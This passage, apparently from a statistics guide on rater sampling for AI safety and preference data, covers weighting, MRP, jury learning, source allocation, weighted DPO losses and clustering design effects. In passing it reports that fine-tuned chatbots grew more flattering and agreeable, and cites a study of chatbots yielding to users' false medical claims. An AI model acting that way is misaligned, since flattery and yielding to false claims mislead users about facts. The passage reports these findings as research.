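Capping the weights at 7 adds half a point of bias but lowers the standard error enough to reduce the total error slightly. With four times as many ratings in the same proportions, the standard errors halve but the bias remains. The capped estimate then has a total error of 0.83 points, compared with 0.74 for the untrimmed one. A cap that reduces the total error in a pilot can therefore be too low for the full study.

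Trimming is usually a poor choice when the largest weights belong to a large group. When the pool is split into equal thirds, capping A's weight of 2.4 at 2.0 raises the total error from 1.37 to 1.55 points. Trimming a small group's weights also calls for caution, because it reduces the influence of people the pool already under-represents, who in this example are the most likely to see harm. Recruiting 15 more members of C would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points without adding bias.

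### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Trimming reduces the influence of a small group's noisy average. A developer can instead make that average less noisy by using information from other groups, as in *multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP). A statistical model first estimates the flag rate for every combination of traits. The developer then averages these estimates, weighting each by that combination's share of the population. Andrew Gelman and Thomas Little developed the method in 1997, and political scientists later used it to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls.

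Like a composite estimator, the model pulls the estimates for small groups towards the others. In a simplified version, the share of the estimate that comes from the group's own average is

V ÷ (V + Sₕ² ÷ nₕ),

where V is the variance of the true flag rates across groups. Suppose V is 0.01, meaning that groups typically differ from the general average by 10 points, and half of 20 raters from C flag an item. The group's own average gets a share of 0.44, and the estimate is about 31%, between C's 50% and the general 15%. With 200 raters the share is 0.89 and the estimate about 46%. A full model usually works with several traits, so an estimate for older Black women can draw on older people, Black people and women.

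Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, tested MRP on a Korean survey of media use. Kim used the rates in the full 2024 sample of 8,675 people as the correct values for 14 groups defined by sex and age, then repeatedly drew samples of about 50 to 800 people and compared several estimators. At every sample size, MRP had the lowest error of the methods that used only the sample. With 100 people, it estimated the groups' rates about as well as simple group averages did with 400.

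This fourfold saving applies to estimates for each group, not to the population average, for which a sample of 100 is already more informative. Media use also probably varies more smoothly with age than opinions about harm do. Kim cites earlier research on 89 political issues in which the method's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. Demographic traits predict safety ratings weakly, so the model will probably pull small groups strongly towards the average, which carries the same risk for unusual groups as a composite estimator does.

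The model's uncertainty intervals also need checking. In Kim's test, they contained the true rate less often than they should have, and the gap widened as the sample grew. A developer who uses such an interval to declare an item safe for a small group could be overconfident.

When the same people rate many items, the model also needs a term for each rater. Without it, the model treats many ratings from one person as if they came from many people. Maurer and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a set of ratings of short texts, with and without this term. Adding the term hardly changed the estimated difference for Black raters, which went from 0.183 to 0.187, but it raised the standard error from 0.045 to 0.160, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

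Some researchers try to fill gaps with answers that a language model generates in the role of a group member. None of the methods Kim specified in advance for using these answers showed a reliable advantage over MRP. Adding the answers to the MRP model as a predictor helped with groups that had no respondents, but Kim devised this version after the main test. The survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19, but every simulated teenager was 19 because the character descriptions used to generate the answers included nobody younger.

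Simulated ratings are much safer when the developer checks them against human ratings. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to rate how offensive comments would seem to different age groups. The intervals for each group's average rating contained the true average only 13% of the time. Using a small sample of human ratings to estimate and correct the model's average error for each group raised this to 95%. The sample typically included only about 22 ratings from people aged 50 or over, so even a small human sample can reveal a large error.

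### Jury learning

Unlike MRP, which estimates the opinions of groups, *jury learning* predicts how each existing rater would rate a new item. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained their model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 people. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about each rater and the rater's groups.

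The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings of the comment and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and reports the median of the 100 averages, so one unusual draw has little influence.

A jury's make-up works like a set of weights. In the three-group example, a jury of 20 with 16 members from A, three from B and one from C would reproduce the population average if the predictions were accurate. A jury with equal numbers from each group would give 30%. Jury learning lets the developer change the jury's make-up without collecting new ratings, even from one comment to the next, but the developer still has to decide which jury is right.

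On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from the raters' identities. This fits the finding in *Beyond Demographics* that models learn about particular raters and gain almost nothing from the demographic traits of people they have not seen. Jury learning can make better use of the members of C already in the pool, but it helps little if C is missing.

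Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16 moderators. These juries had 2.9 times the original pool's share of non-White people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. On average, the resulting decisions differed from the standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, and raters had disagreed more about these comments than about the others. The 14% figure may overstate the effect of the juries' make-up, because the comparison changed both the jury and the type of model. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original pool would have separated the two effects.

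If the available members of C are unusual, every simulated jury drawn from them will be unusual in the same way. Drawing 100 juries from ten people adds no information about the rest of their group, so the spread of results across juries understates the uncertainty about the population. Gordon and colleagues warn that the model will also reproduce any errors in the record of who belongs to which group.

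### Buying ratings from several sources

The developer may be able to choose among several sources with different prices and mixes of raters, such as an open crowdwork platform and a more expensive survey panel, rather than having to accept one pool's mix, as assumed so far. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, work out how to divide a budget among such sources.

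They assume that the developer knows the share of each group at every source and in the target population, but learns a particular person's group only after paying for that person's answer. Write qₕ for group h's share of the target population, and aₕ for its expected share of all the answers bought. The effective sample size of a plan is

number of answers ÷ Σ (qₕ² ÷ aₕ).

The sum Σ qₕ² ÷ aₕ is Kish's design effect, which is the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. Group h supplies a fraction aₕ of the answers and makes up a fraction qₕ of the population, so each of its answers has weight qₕ ÷ aₕ. The mean weight is then 1, and the mean squared weight is the sum. It equals 1 when the sample matches the population and is larger otherwise. The best plan therefore balances the number of answers against the precision lost to unequal weights.

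Their example concerns the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active and 75% are inactive. An urban clinic charges $1 per measurement, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state. With $1,000, the best plan is to take 152 people from the urban clinic and 424 from the rural one, or 576 in all. About 228 of them are active and 348 inactive, so the effective sample size is

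576 ÷ (0.25² ÷ 0.395 + 0.75² ÷ 0.605) ≈ 529.

The rural clinic alone gives 500 people with equal weights, so the effective size is 500. The urban clinic alone gives 1,000 people, but the design effect of 2.89 reduces the effective size to 346.

Mixing helps because, in a sample that matches the population, one more person of either type improves the estimate equally, but people cost half as much at the urban clinic. As the developer buys more urban measurements, active people become plentiful in the sample and inactive people become more valuable. Under the best plan, an extra dollar improves the estimate by the same amount at either clinic. Compared with that plan, matching the population reduces the effective sample size by only about 6%, which raises the standard error by about 3%.

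The developer's aim can completely change this ranking. If both group averages matter equally, the best plan is to collect about 600 urban and 200 rural measurements.

| Plan | Urban | Rural | Effective size for the population average | Combined variance of the two group averages, relative to the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the population average | 152 | 424 | 529 | 1.30 |
| Match the population | 0 | 500 | 500 | 1.91 |
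| Cheapest source only | 1,000 | 0 | 346 | 1.12 |
| Best for both group averages | 600 | 200 | 454 | 1.00 |

Recruiting raters in proportion to each group's share of the population is nearly the best plan for estimating the population average, but by far the worst for estimating the group averages. A developer who wants to know what each group thinks may do better with the cheap platform, whose mix of raters does not match the population.

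Harding and colleagues prove that choosing the plan with the largest effective sample size, and then post-stratifying, is *minimax optimal*. This means that no other combination of plan and estimator has a smaller worst-case average squared error, apart from terms that become negligible as the budget grows. The worst case is taken over all patterns of answers in which the group averages lie within a fixed range and the variance within each group is at most σ².

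The proof bounds the worst-case error from below and above. For the lower bound, the team assumes that each group's average is drawn at random from the permitted range. With nₕ answers from a group, even the best possible estimator then has an average squared error of about σ² ÷ nₕ for that group, and adding these errors with weights qₕ² gives σ² divided by the effective sample size. The worst case must be at least as bad as this average. For the upper bound, the team shows that the error of the post-stratified estimate is at most the same amount plus a small correction for the chance that a group turns up less often than expected. The two bounds agree, so no method can do substantially better than post-stratification in the worst case. The range must be fixed because a group might by chance supply no answers, and without limits on its average the error could then be arbitrarily large.

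Like Kish's method, the guarantee assumes that ratings vary equally within every group, since the worst case allows every group to be as divided as the most divided one. If a pilot shows that raters in group A nearly always agree with each other, a developer can improve the plan by replacing qₕ² with qₕ²Sₕ², as in Neyman allocation, where Sₕ is the standard deviation of ratings within group h.

In simulations with 10 or 20 sources, the plan clearly outperformed simpler ones, including taking equal numbers from every source and matching the population as closely as possible. But the sources' prices varied widely, from 2 cents to $4 in one simulation. Rater platforms probably differ less in price, so the 6% gain in the clinic example may be a better guide to what a developer can expect.

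The method suits traits that a platform does not record, such as experience of online harassment, which the developer may have to ask about in a questionnaire after the rating task. Suppose 25% of the population have been harassed, compared with 80% of the raters on a $1 platform, while a $2 panel matches the population. These numbers are the same as in the clinic example, so the best plan is 152 ratings from the platform and 424 from the panel. If the platform already records the trait, as it might with age, the developer can select people by that trait before paying them, and the allocation formulas for ordinary strata apply.

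This plan is best only if members of a group answer alike whichever source they come from. Harding and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the groups are informative enough, and give the example of patients who share a disease, age and genetic markers. Age and experience of harassment may be much less informative about how someone judges a chatbot. People who rate for a living may have seen thousands of abusive messages, far more than panel members with the same background.

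A small difference between how platform raters and panel members of the same group rate items is enough to cancel the gain from using both. Under the best plan, platform raters carry about 20% of the total weight, so if they flag an item 5 percentage points less often than panel members of the same group, and the panel is right, the estimate is 1 point too low. For an item that divides each group evenly, a difference of 2.6 points makes the mixed plan no better than using the panel alone. With ten times the budget, a difference of 0.8 points is enough.

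A developer can test the assumption by giving the same items to raters from both sources and comparing their answers within each group. Detecting a difference of 2 or 3 points on a single item takes thousands of raters, so the comparison has to cover many items, but opposite differences could then cancel out in the average. Agreement between the sources would not show that either is representative, since people on both may differ from the rest of the population in the same way. When the sources cost nearly the same, a developer would do better to buy from the one that recruits more carefully than to pursue a gain of a few per cent.

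## What balanced and weighted ratings do to trained models

Weighting can make an average rating representative of the population, but developers collect many of their ratings to train models rather than to report averages. The weights can affect a model's behaviour only if the developer includes them in the training calculation.

### Weights in the training loss

In training, the developer adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions depart from the ratings. If a safety classifier gives an item a probability q of being unsafe, the usual loss is −ln(q) when a rater flags the item and −ln(1 − q) when a rater passes it. For a preference, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula gives to the rater's actual choice. Write wᵢ for the weight of rater i and Lᵢ for the average loss over that rater's Nᵢ ratings. The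 weighted loss is

Σ wᵢLᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

For a single item that every rater judges once, this loss is smallest when q equals the weighted share of flags. If each group in the three-group example supplies a third of the ratings, a classifier trained without weighting the ratings learns to predict 30%, while one trained with weighting learns to predict the true 15%.

Averaging the loss for each rater means dividing the loss on every rating by Nᵢ, the number of ratings that rater gave. Without this division, someone who compares 200 pairs of answers has 20 times the influence of an equally weighted rater who compares 10. The division also changes which group weights are correct. Suppose two groups each make up half of the population and half of the raters, but members of the first group give twice as many ratings. Weights based on shares of the ratings are 0.75 for the first group and 1.5 for the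 second. Using these weights and also dividing by Nᵢ corrects the same imbalance twice, which gives the second group two thirds of the influence. When the loss is divided by Nᵢ, the weights should be based on each group's share of the raters instead.

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a modest change in the weighted share of preferences can have a large effect. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely before training, and a weighted share p of raters prefer answer 1. The loss is smallest when the chatbot's odds of giving answer 1 are

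(p ÷ (1 − p)) raised to the power 1 ÷ β,

where β is the constant in the DPO formula. With β = 0.1, a 60% preference leads to answer 1 about 98% of the time. If weighting lowers the preference to 45%, the figure drops to 12%. Lowering a preference from 90% to 75% changes almost nothing. Real models share parameters across prompts and stop training before they reach this optimum, but weights should still matter most where opinion is nearly even.

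A balanced pool of raters does not produce a chatbot that gives each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that conventional preference learning often favours the more widely held opinions, and they propose a method whose results follow the population shares.

### When weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights affect deep networks early in training but matter less with further passes through the data, provided the network can fit all of it. A network that fits every rating has a loss near zero on each one, so multiplying that loss by a weight of 10 makes little difference. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern for image classification,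 where differently weighted models made similar predictions after several hundred passes. A developer who fine-tunes for only two or three passes probably keeps much of the weights' effect.

Conflicting ratings of the same item prevent this fading, because no model can fit both a flag and a pass for one text, and the weights then determine the compromise. Preference datasets often lack multiple ratings of the same item because raters write their own prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. It also reports that chatbots' candidate answers to a prompt are often too similar for training to recover common differences in what people want, a problem that weighting the ratings cannot fix.

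### Duplicating ratings from the scarce group

The simplest way to apply weights is to copy ratings. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* tests this on 3,000 tweets, each with 12 original ratings for offensive language and for hate speech. The team simulated a population in which half the raters were lenient and half were strict. If a share p of the original raters had flagged a tweet, a lenient rater flagged it with probability p − d and a strict one with probability p + d, with both probabilities kept between 0 and 1. The shift d ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points.

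| Training set | Lenient ratings per tweet | Strict ratings per tweet | Expected share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | p |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | p − d/3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 | p − d/2 |
| Repaired | 6 | 3, each used twice | p |

The team trained a classifier on each set and measured calibration as the average gap between the predicted probability and the original share of flags. For offensive language, both skewed sets worsened calibration, more so as d grew, while the repaired set did about as well as the balanced one. The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, hardly differed between the four sets. Recall is the share of truly offensive tweets that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that are truly offensive.

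F1 didn't reveal the problem because it depends only on whether each prediction falls above or below the cut-off for a flag. Even with d at 30 points, the first skewed set lowers the expected share by 10 points, which changes the majority label only for tweets that 50% to 60% of the original raters had flagged. A developer who checks only F1 could easily overlook a skewed pool.

For hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, duplication did not improve calibration. With shifts of 10 to 20 points, the balanced set had the worst calibration of the four. The team attributes this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation, and the arithmetic supports the second explanation. If none of the original raters flagged a tweet, lenient raters' probability of flagging it cannot fall below zero, but strict raters' probability rises to d. The expected share of flags is d/2 in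 the balanced set and d/3 in the first skewed set, so the skewed set is closer to the benchmark, the original share of zero.

This null result is therefore weak evidence against duplication. Among tweets that 40% to 60% of the original raters had flagged, where the limits of 0 and 1 do not interfere, duplication appeared to improve calibration for both labels. The experiment still tested duplication under favourable conditions, since simulated raters differed only by type and the developer knew every rater's type.

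Copying a rating affects the loss in the same way as giving it a weight of 2, and adds no information. If a strict rater misread a tweet, the copy repeats the mistake. When half the raters of each type would flag a tweet, the variance of the balanced estimate is 0.25 ÷ 12 with 12 separate ratings. With six lenient ratings and three strict ones, each copied once, it is 0.25 × (0.25 ÷ 6 + 0.25 ÷ 3) = 0.25 ÷ 8. The 12 rows in the repaired set are therefore only as precise as eight separate ratings, the effective sample size that Kish's formula gives. A developer also has to avoid putting copies of the same rating in both the training and test data, or memorisation will raise the test score. The PAIR team avoided this by splitting the data by tweet.

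### Training on a panel drawn by lot

PRISM, a dataset of chatbot feedback, is unusual in linking preferences to detailed information about raters. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants filled in a survey about their background and the behaviour they wanted from chatbots, then held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 responses. In each conversation, they wrote their own opening prompt, scored answers from up to four models from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they liked best. The UK and US samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers recruited everyone else through 33 studies in other countries, and the whole sample leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

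*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses PRISM to compare selecting a balanced panel of raters with weighting all the raters. The team set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match US adults. The largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. Many panels of that size met the quotas, so a computer program set up a lottery among them. It set the odds to make the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

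For the *hard panel*, the team drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs of answers. For the *soft panel*, it kept all 1,394 raters with usable data and their 57,750 pairs, and weighted each rater by πᵢ, the rater's probability of being selected in the lottery. Both schemes divide by Nᵢ. Rater i is on the panel in a share πᵢ of draws, so averaging the hard panel's loss over all possible draws multiplies each Lᵢ by πᵢ and gives exactly the soft panel's loss.

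Weighting by πᵢ is appropriate in PRISM because the lottery did not determine who gave ratings. Everyone in the pool had already done so, and πᵢ measures how often a balanced panel would include that person. Members of an over-represented group compete for a limited number of places, so their probabilities, and therefore their weights, are low. Surveys usually weight by 1 ÷ πᵢ instead, because πᵢ is then the chance that a person was selected to respond. If a survey selects one person in 1,000 from a city and one in 100 from a village, each city respondent represents ten times as many people as each village respondent.

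In the three-group example, suppose the 1,000 raters come equally from A, B and C, and a lottery selects a panel of 100 with 80, 15 and 5 members. The selection probabilities are 0.24, 0.045 and 0.015, exactly a tenth of the post-stratification weights of 2.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Weighting raters by the inverse of these probabilities would give C, which is 5% of the population, about 72% of the total weight. With quotas on several traits, the probabilities are no longer exactly proportional to the weights, but they serve the same purpose.

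The team trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with DPO. It then tested them on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the models' answers five times per question.

| Comparison | Share won by the first model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4% |
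| Hard panel against PRISM's US sample | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2% |
| Soft panel against full pool | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4% |

The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models. The team concludes that demographic representativeness brings the model closer to the values of a representative public, and that ensuring it when collecting preferences works better than correcting for a lack of it afterwards.

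That conclusion is doubtful because the soft panel has the same demographic target as the average hard panel and ten times as much data. If representativeness were the main cause, the soft panel should have done roughly as well. Equal average losses don't guarantee equally good models, but a gap between 52% and 62% needs an explanation, and something other than representativeness probably accounts for much of the hard panel's lead.

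One possible explanation for the ranking is repetition. Every model trained for the same number of steps, equal to two passes through the full pool, so the hard-panel model saw each of its pairs about 20 times and the US-sample model about 12 times. These two models came first and second. All the models started from a version of Llama without chat training, and more repetition may have taught them to answer questions better. When the team shortened training so that the models' parameters changed by similar amounts, the ranking held and the gaps shrank slightly, but the hard-panel model still saw each pair about 12 times. Training a model on data from 145 randomly drawn raters, with the same number of repetitions, would have tested this explanation directly, but none of the five models in the comparison was trained this way.

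The team also drew only one panel, so the narrow intervals reflect variation between questions and rankings, not how much the result would change with another 145 people. The quotas and the principles were American, but only 56 panel members were in the United States. The panel still beat the US sample of 230 raters. Matching Americans on religion and education might matter more than living in America, or, as the team suggests, the lottery might better cover rare combinations of traits. Luck or repetition could explain the result at least as well.

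Even the soft panel's small win could have come from either the weights or the division by Nᵢ, since the full-pool model used neither. The division gives every rater equal influence, which might have helped regardless of demographics.

Small differences are also hard to trust because the judge was a model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o simulate returning PRISM participants and rank four models from the participants' own conversations. Its overall scores for the models correlated almost perfectly with the human ones, but it reversed the order of the top two models, which people had rated nearly the same. It identified a person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 69% for the person's own ratings of the same conversations. GPT-5.2 is a newer model and had a different task, and its repeated rankings agreed well with one another. It could still make the same error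 each time, however, and even a small error of this kind could account for a 52% win rate.

### Training on one group at a time

If the mix of raters matters, models trained on different groups' ratings should behave differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses that a model without safety filters gave to prompts about gender, and rated each response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings.

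Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Black raters' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher than White raters', and conservatives' were 27% higher than liberals'. The team trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings separately, using the same number of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

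| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

Training a model on ratings of one quality did not detectably change the other. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness (p = 0.86).

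Differences in average ratings alone cannot explain these results, because DPO uses only which of two responses scored higher. If a group gave every response an extra point, the same responses would still score higher. The groups must have ranked some responses differently, and chance could be part of the reason. All seven models learned from the same people's ratings, so their agreement does not show that another sample of raters would give the same result. The extended version of the paper (2025) lists only 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of each quality. Comparing two models trained on random halves of one group would show how large a difference to expect from chance.

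Using GPT-4o-mini to score the responses adds uncertainty as well. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time in a check of 50 responses, which is weak evidence that it can reliably measure differences of 3 to 5 points. A lower toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini also doesn't show that the group whose ratings trained the model would find its responses less toxic.

Technical choices had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did.

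| Choice | Extra reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of yes-or-no | 0.044 |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The team tried only one setup of each method, on a combined toxicity and emotional-awareness dataset, so the result in the last row may not hold for other setups or datasets.

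The result on disagreement matters most for a developer who pays for a diverse pool. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority vote and 0.039 for training only on items where all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement carries useful information. However, the training sets also differed in size, since raters disagreed on about 85% of items and requiring unanimity discards most of the data.

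Averaging the ratings is a fairer comparison with a majority vote, because both produce one label per item. Averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. A majority vote did little better than picking one rater's answer, which gave 0.146. With about three raters per item and five possible answers, many items had no majority, and the team broke ties at random. A developer who recruits a balanced pool can therefore lose much of its value by combining the ratings with a majority vote.

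### What a better mix of raters cannot change

More ratings from a group do not guarantee that models will agree with it. In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, models agreed least with the largest demographic group in the pool, which had 169 raters. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same gap, and the study suggests that it arises before developers train them for the task. The finding is observational, since nobody varied the group's size, but it is a reason not to judge a dataset by how many raters each group has.

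The best human evidence on how much a different mix of raters could improve satisfaction comes from PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. One was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences, and another also learned a separate adjustment for each participant.

| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating out of 100, relative to the original model |
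|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 0 |
| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Pooled preferences with individual adjustment | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Adjusting the model to each person added only about 1.5 points to the gain from pooled training, and participants did not rank the personalised model first significantly more or less often than the pooled model after a full conversation. Changing group weights in a single shared model is a much cruder adjustment, so its average benefit is probably small too. This inference is rough, because another way of personalising might do better, and the average gain can be small even when a small group gains a lot. The results also measure satisfaction with a conversation, which is different from noticing harm.

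Part of the gain from pooled training came from traits that many raters reward. The two fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in a first response raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. Controlling for length greatly reduced the pooled model's advantage. Fine-tuning also increased flattery and excessive agreement, which participants rated favourably even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. Because group weights can only correct preferences that differ between groups, they cannot remove a preference that all groups share.

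Developers can address such shared preferences separately. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO picked up raters' biases towards features such as length and formatting in every setting tested. Its alternative, which adjusts for these features during training, removed most of the bias. A developer comparing two rater pools should at least check whether the resulting models' responses differ in length, since both human and automated judges can rate a model as better aligned merely because its responses are longer.

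## How many raters per item, and how many items per rater

The allocation formulas for a single item count every rating as separate evidence, which is correct because each person rates the item once. Over a whole project, however, one person may rate hundreds of items, and a habit such as flagging almost anything will affect all of those ratings. A developer who buys 1,000 ratings from ten people therefore learns much less about a group than one who buys them from 1,000 people.

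### Items, raters and the remainder

A simple model treats each rating as the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a rater effect and a remainder. The item effect is positive for items that people flag more than average, and the rater effect is positive for people who flag more than average. The remainder holds everything else, such as one person's particular dislike of one joke. If every rater judges the same number of items and every item gets the same number of ratings, then

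variance of the average rating = V(item) ÷ number of items + V(rater) ÷ number of distinct raters + V(remainder) ÷ number of ratings.

Each V is the variance of one kind of effect. The divisors differ because the average contains one effect for each item, one for each rater and one remainder for each rating.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) estimates these variances at 0.871 for items, 0.145 for raters and 0.391 for the remainder, based on human ratings of the appropriateness of replies in a second language. The table applies them to four ways of collecting 1,000 ratings, with each V divided by the relevant number.

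| Items | Raters | Items per rater | Item part | Rater part | Remainder | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.0087 | 0.0145 | 0.0004 | 0.154 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0145 | 0.0004 | 0.126 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.0087 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.103 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.052 |

With only ten raters, a tenfold increase in items barely helps, because the variance due to raters stays the same. Items probably account for less of the variance in safety ratings than in these ratings, since people disagree more about harm.

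The item part matters only if the items stand for a larger set, such as all the conversations a chatbot might have. A developer who wants the average for exactly these 100 items can leave it out. Otherwise, it limits the precision of the average no matter how many raters are added, as *Power contours* (2019) points out for psychology experiments.

The variance due to raters can also drop out. If the same people rate every item, a harsh rater shifts all the scores equally, so the ranking stays the same. The reliability of the ranking is then V(item) ÷ (V(item) + V(remainder) ÷ raters per item), which is 0.69 for one rater and 0.87 for three. If a different person rated each item, items that went to harsh raters would look worse than they are, and the reliability of a single rating would fall to 0.62.

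### When one person gives two answers

The remainder combines a rater's lasting opinion of a particular item with slips that the rater would not repeat. No calculation can separate the two if each person rates each item only once, a limit that *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes for its own design. A developer can measure the slips by showing raters a few items twice. The variance of the slips is half the average squared difference between the two ratings. For flags, this is half the share of answers that change, so if 10% change, the variance is 0.05.

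Raters change their scores quite often. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 683 pairs of scores in PRISM where the same rater scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 20% of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. PRISM raters scored several models' answers side by side, so some of these changes may reflect differences in the competing answers.

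PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, avoids that problem. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Collecting more ratings averages out raters' mistakes only if the mistakes cancel out, and they may not. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters weren't necessarily right, though. Someone who scores nearly every prompt at 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could also produce the gap in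 scores. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore just remove the lenient ones, so a developer should compare the results with and without them before dropping anyone.

Asking the same person to rate an item again adds less than asking someone new. A second rating from the same person helps average out only their slips, while a rating from a new person also helps average out differences in how harsh raters are in general and in what they think of the item. A few repeats are still worth collecting to measure how consistent raters are.

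### The clustering design effect

Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings by the same person, after allowing for differences between items. Suppose R people from one group each rate m items, and each rating has variance S². The variance of the sum of all Rm ratings contains Rm terms of S². It also contains m(m − 1) terms of ρS² for each person, one for every ordered pair of that person's ratings. The total is Rm × S² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with Rm × S² for independent ratings, so the design effect is

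1 + (items per rater − 1) × ρ.

The table shows what 1,000 ratings from a small group are worth when ρ is 0.1.

| Raters from the group | Items per rater | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same ten people would raise the effective size only from 92 to 99, and no number of ratings from them could raise it above R ÷ ρ, which is 100 here. The correlation ρ varies between tasks. In the second-language ratings it is 0.145 ÷ (0.145 + 0.391), or 0.27, which would reduce the effective size of the 1,000 ratings to 36.

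The quantity to budget is the number of distinct people from each group. This also holds for a single item, since ten people give it ten ratings however many other items they judge. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) makes a similar point about detecting differences between systems. It simulates studies in which 3 to 75 people judge 100 documents, with three judgements per document, and treats the number of people and how evenly the work is divided among them as factors in a study's power.

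Dividing the work unevenly among raters can waste a well-recruited pool. Suppose one of ten raters supplies 550 of the 1,000 ratings and the others supply 50 each. The variance due to raters is then as large as if only about three people had shared the work equally. Capping the number of items per person prevents this.

More people cost more to recruit. If recruiting someone costs r times as much as one rating, the best number of items per person for estimating the group's average is

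√(r × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ).

In the earlier example, finding a member of group C cost $3 and each rating cost $1, so the best number of items per rater is about five. For $1,000, the developer can hire 125 people to rate five items each, which gives an effective sample size of about 446. Hiring ten people to rate 100 items each would cost $1,030 and give an effective sample size of only 92. Spreading the search cost over 100 items makes each rating cheap, but most of those ratings add little information. If training raises the fixed cost to $30 per person, the best number of items per rater rises to about 16.

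Items can form clusters too, so 50 versions of one harmful request amount to fewer than 50 independent tests. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of chatbots that yield to users' false medical claims, applies the same design effect to sets of 48 items, each set about a single medical question.

### One rating per item, or many

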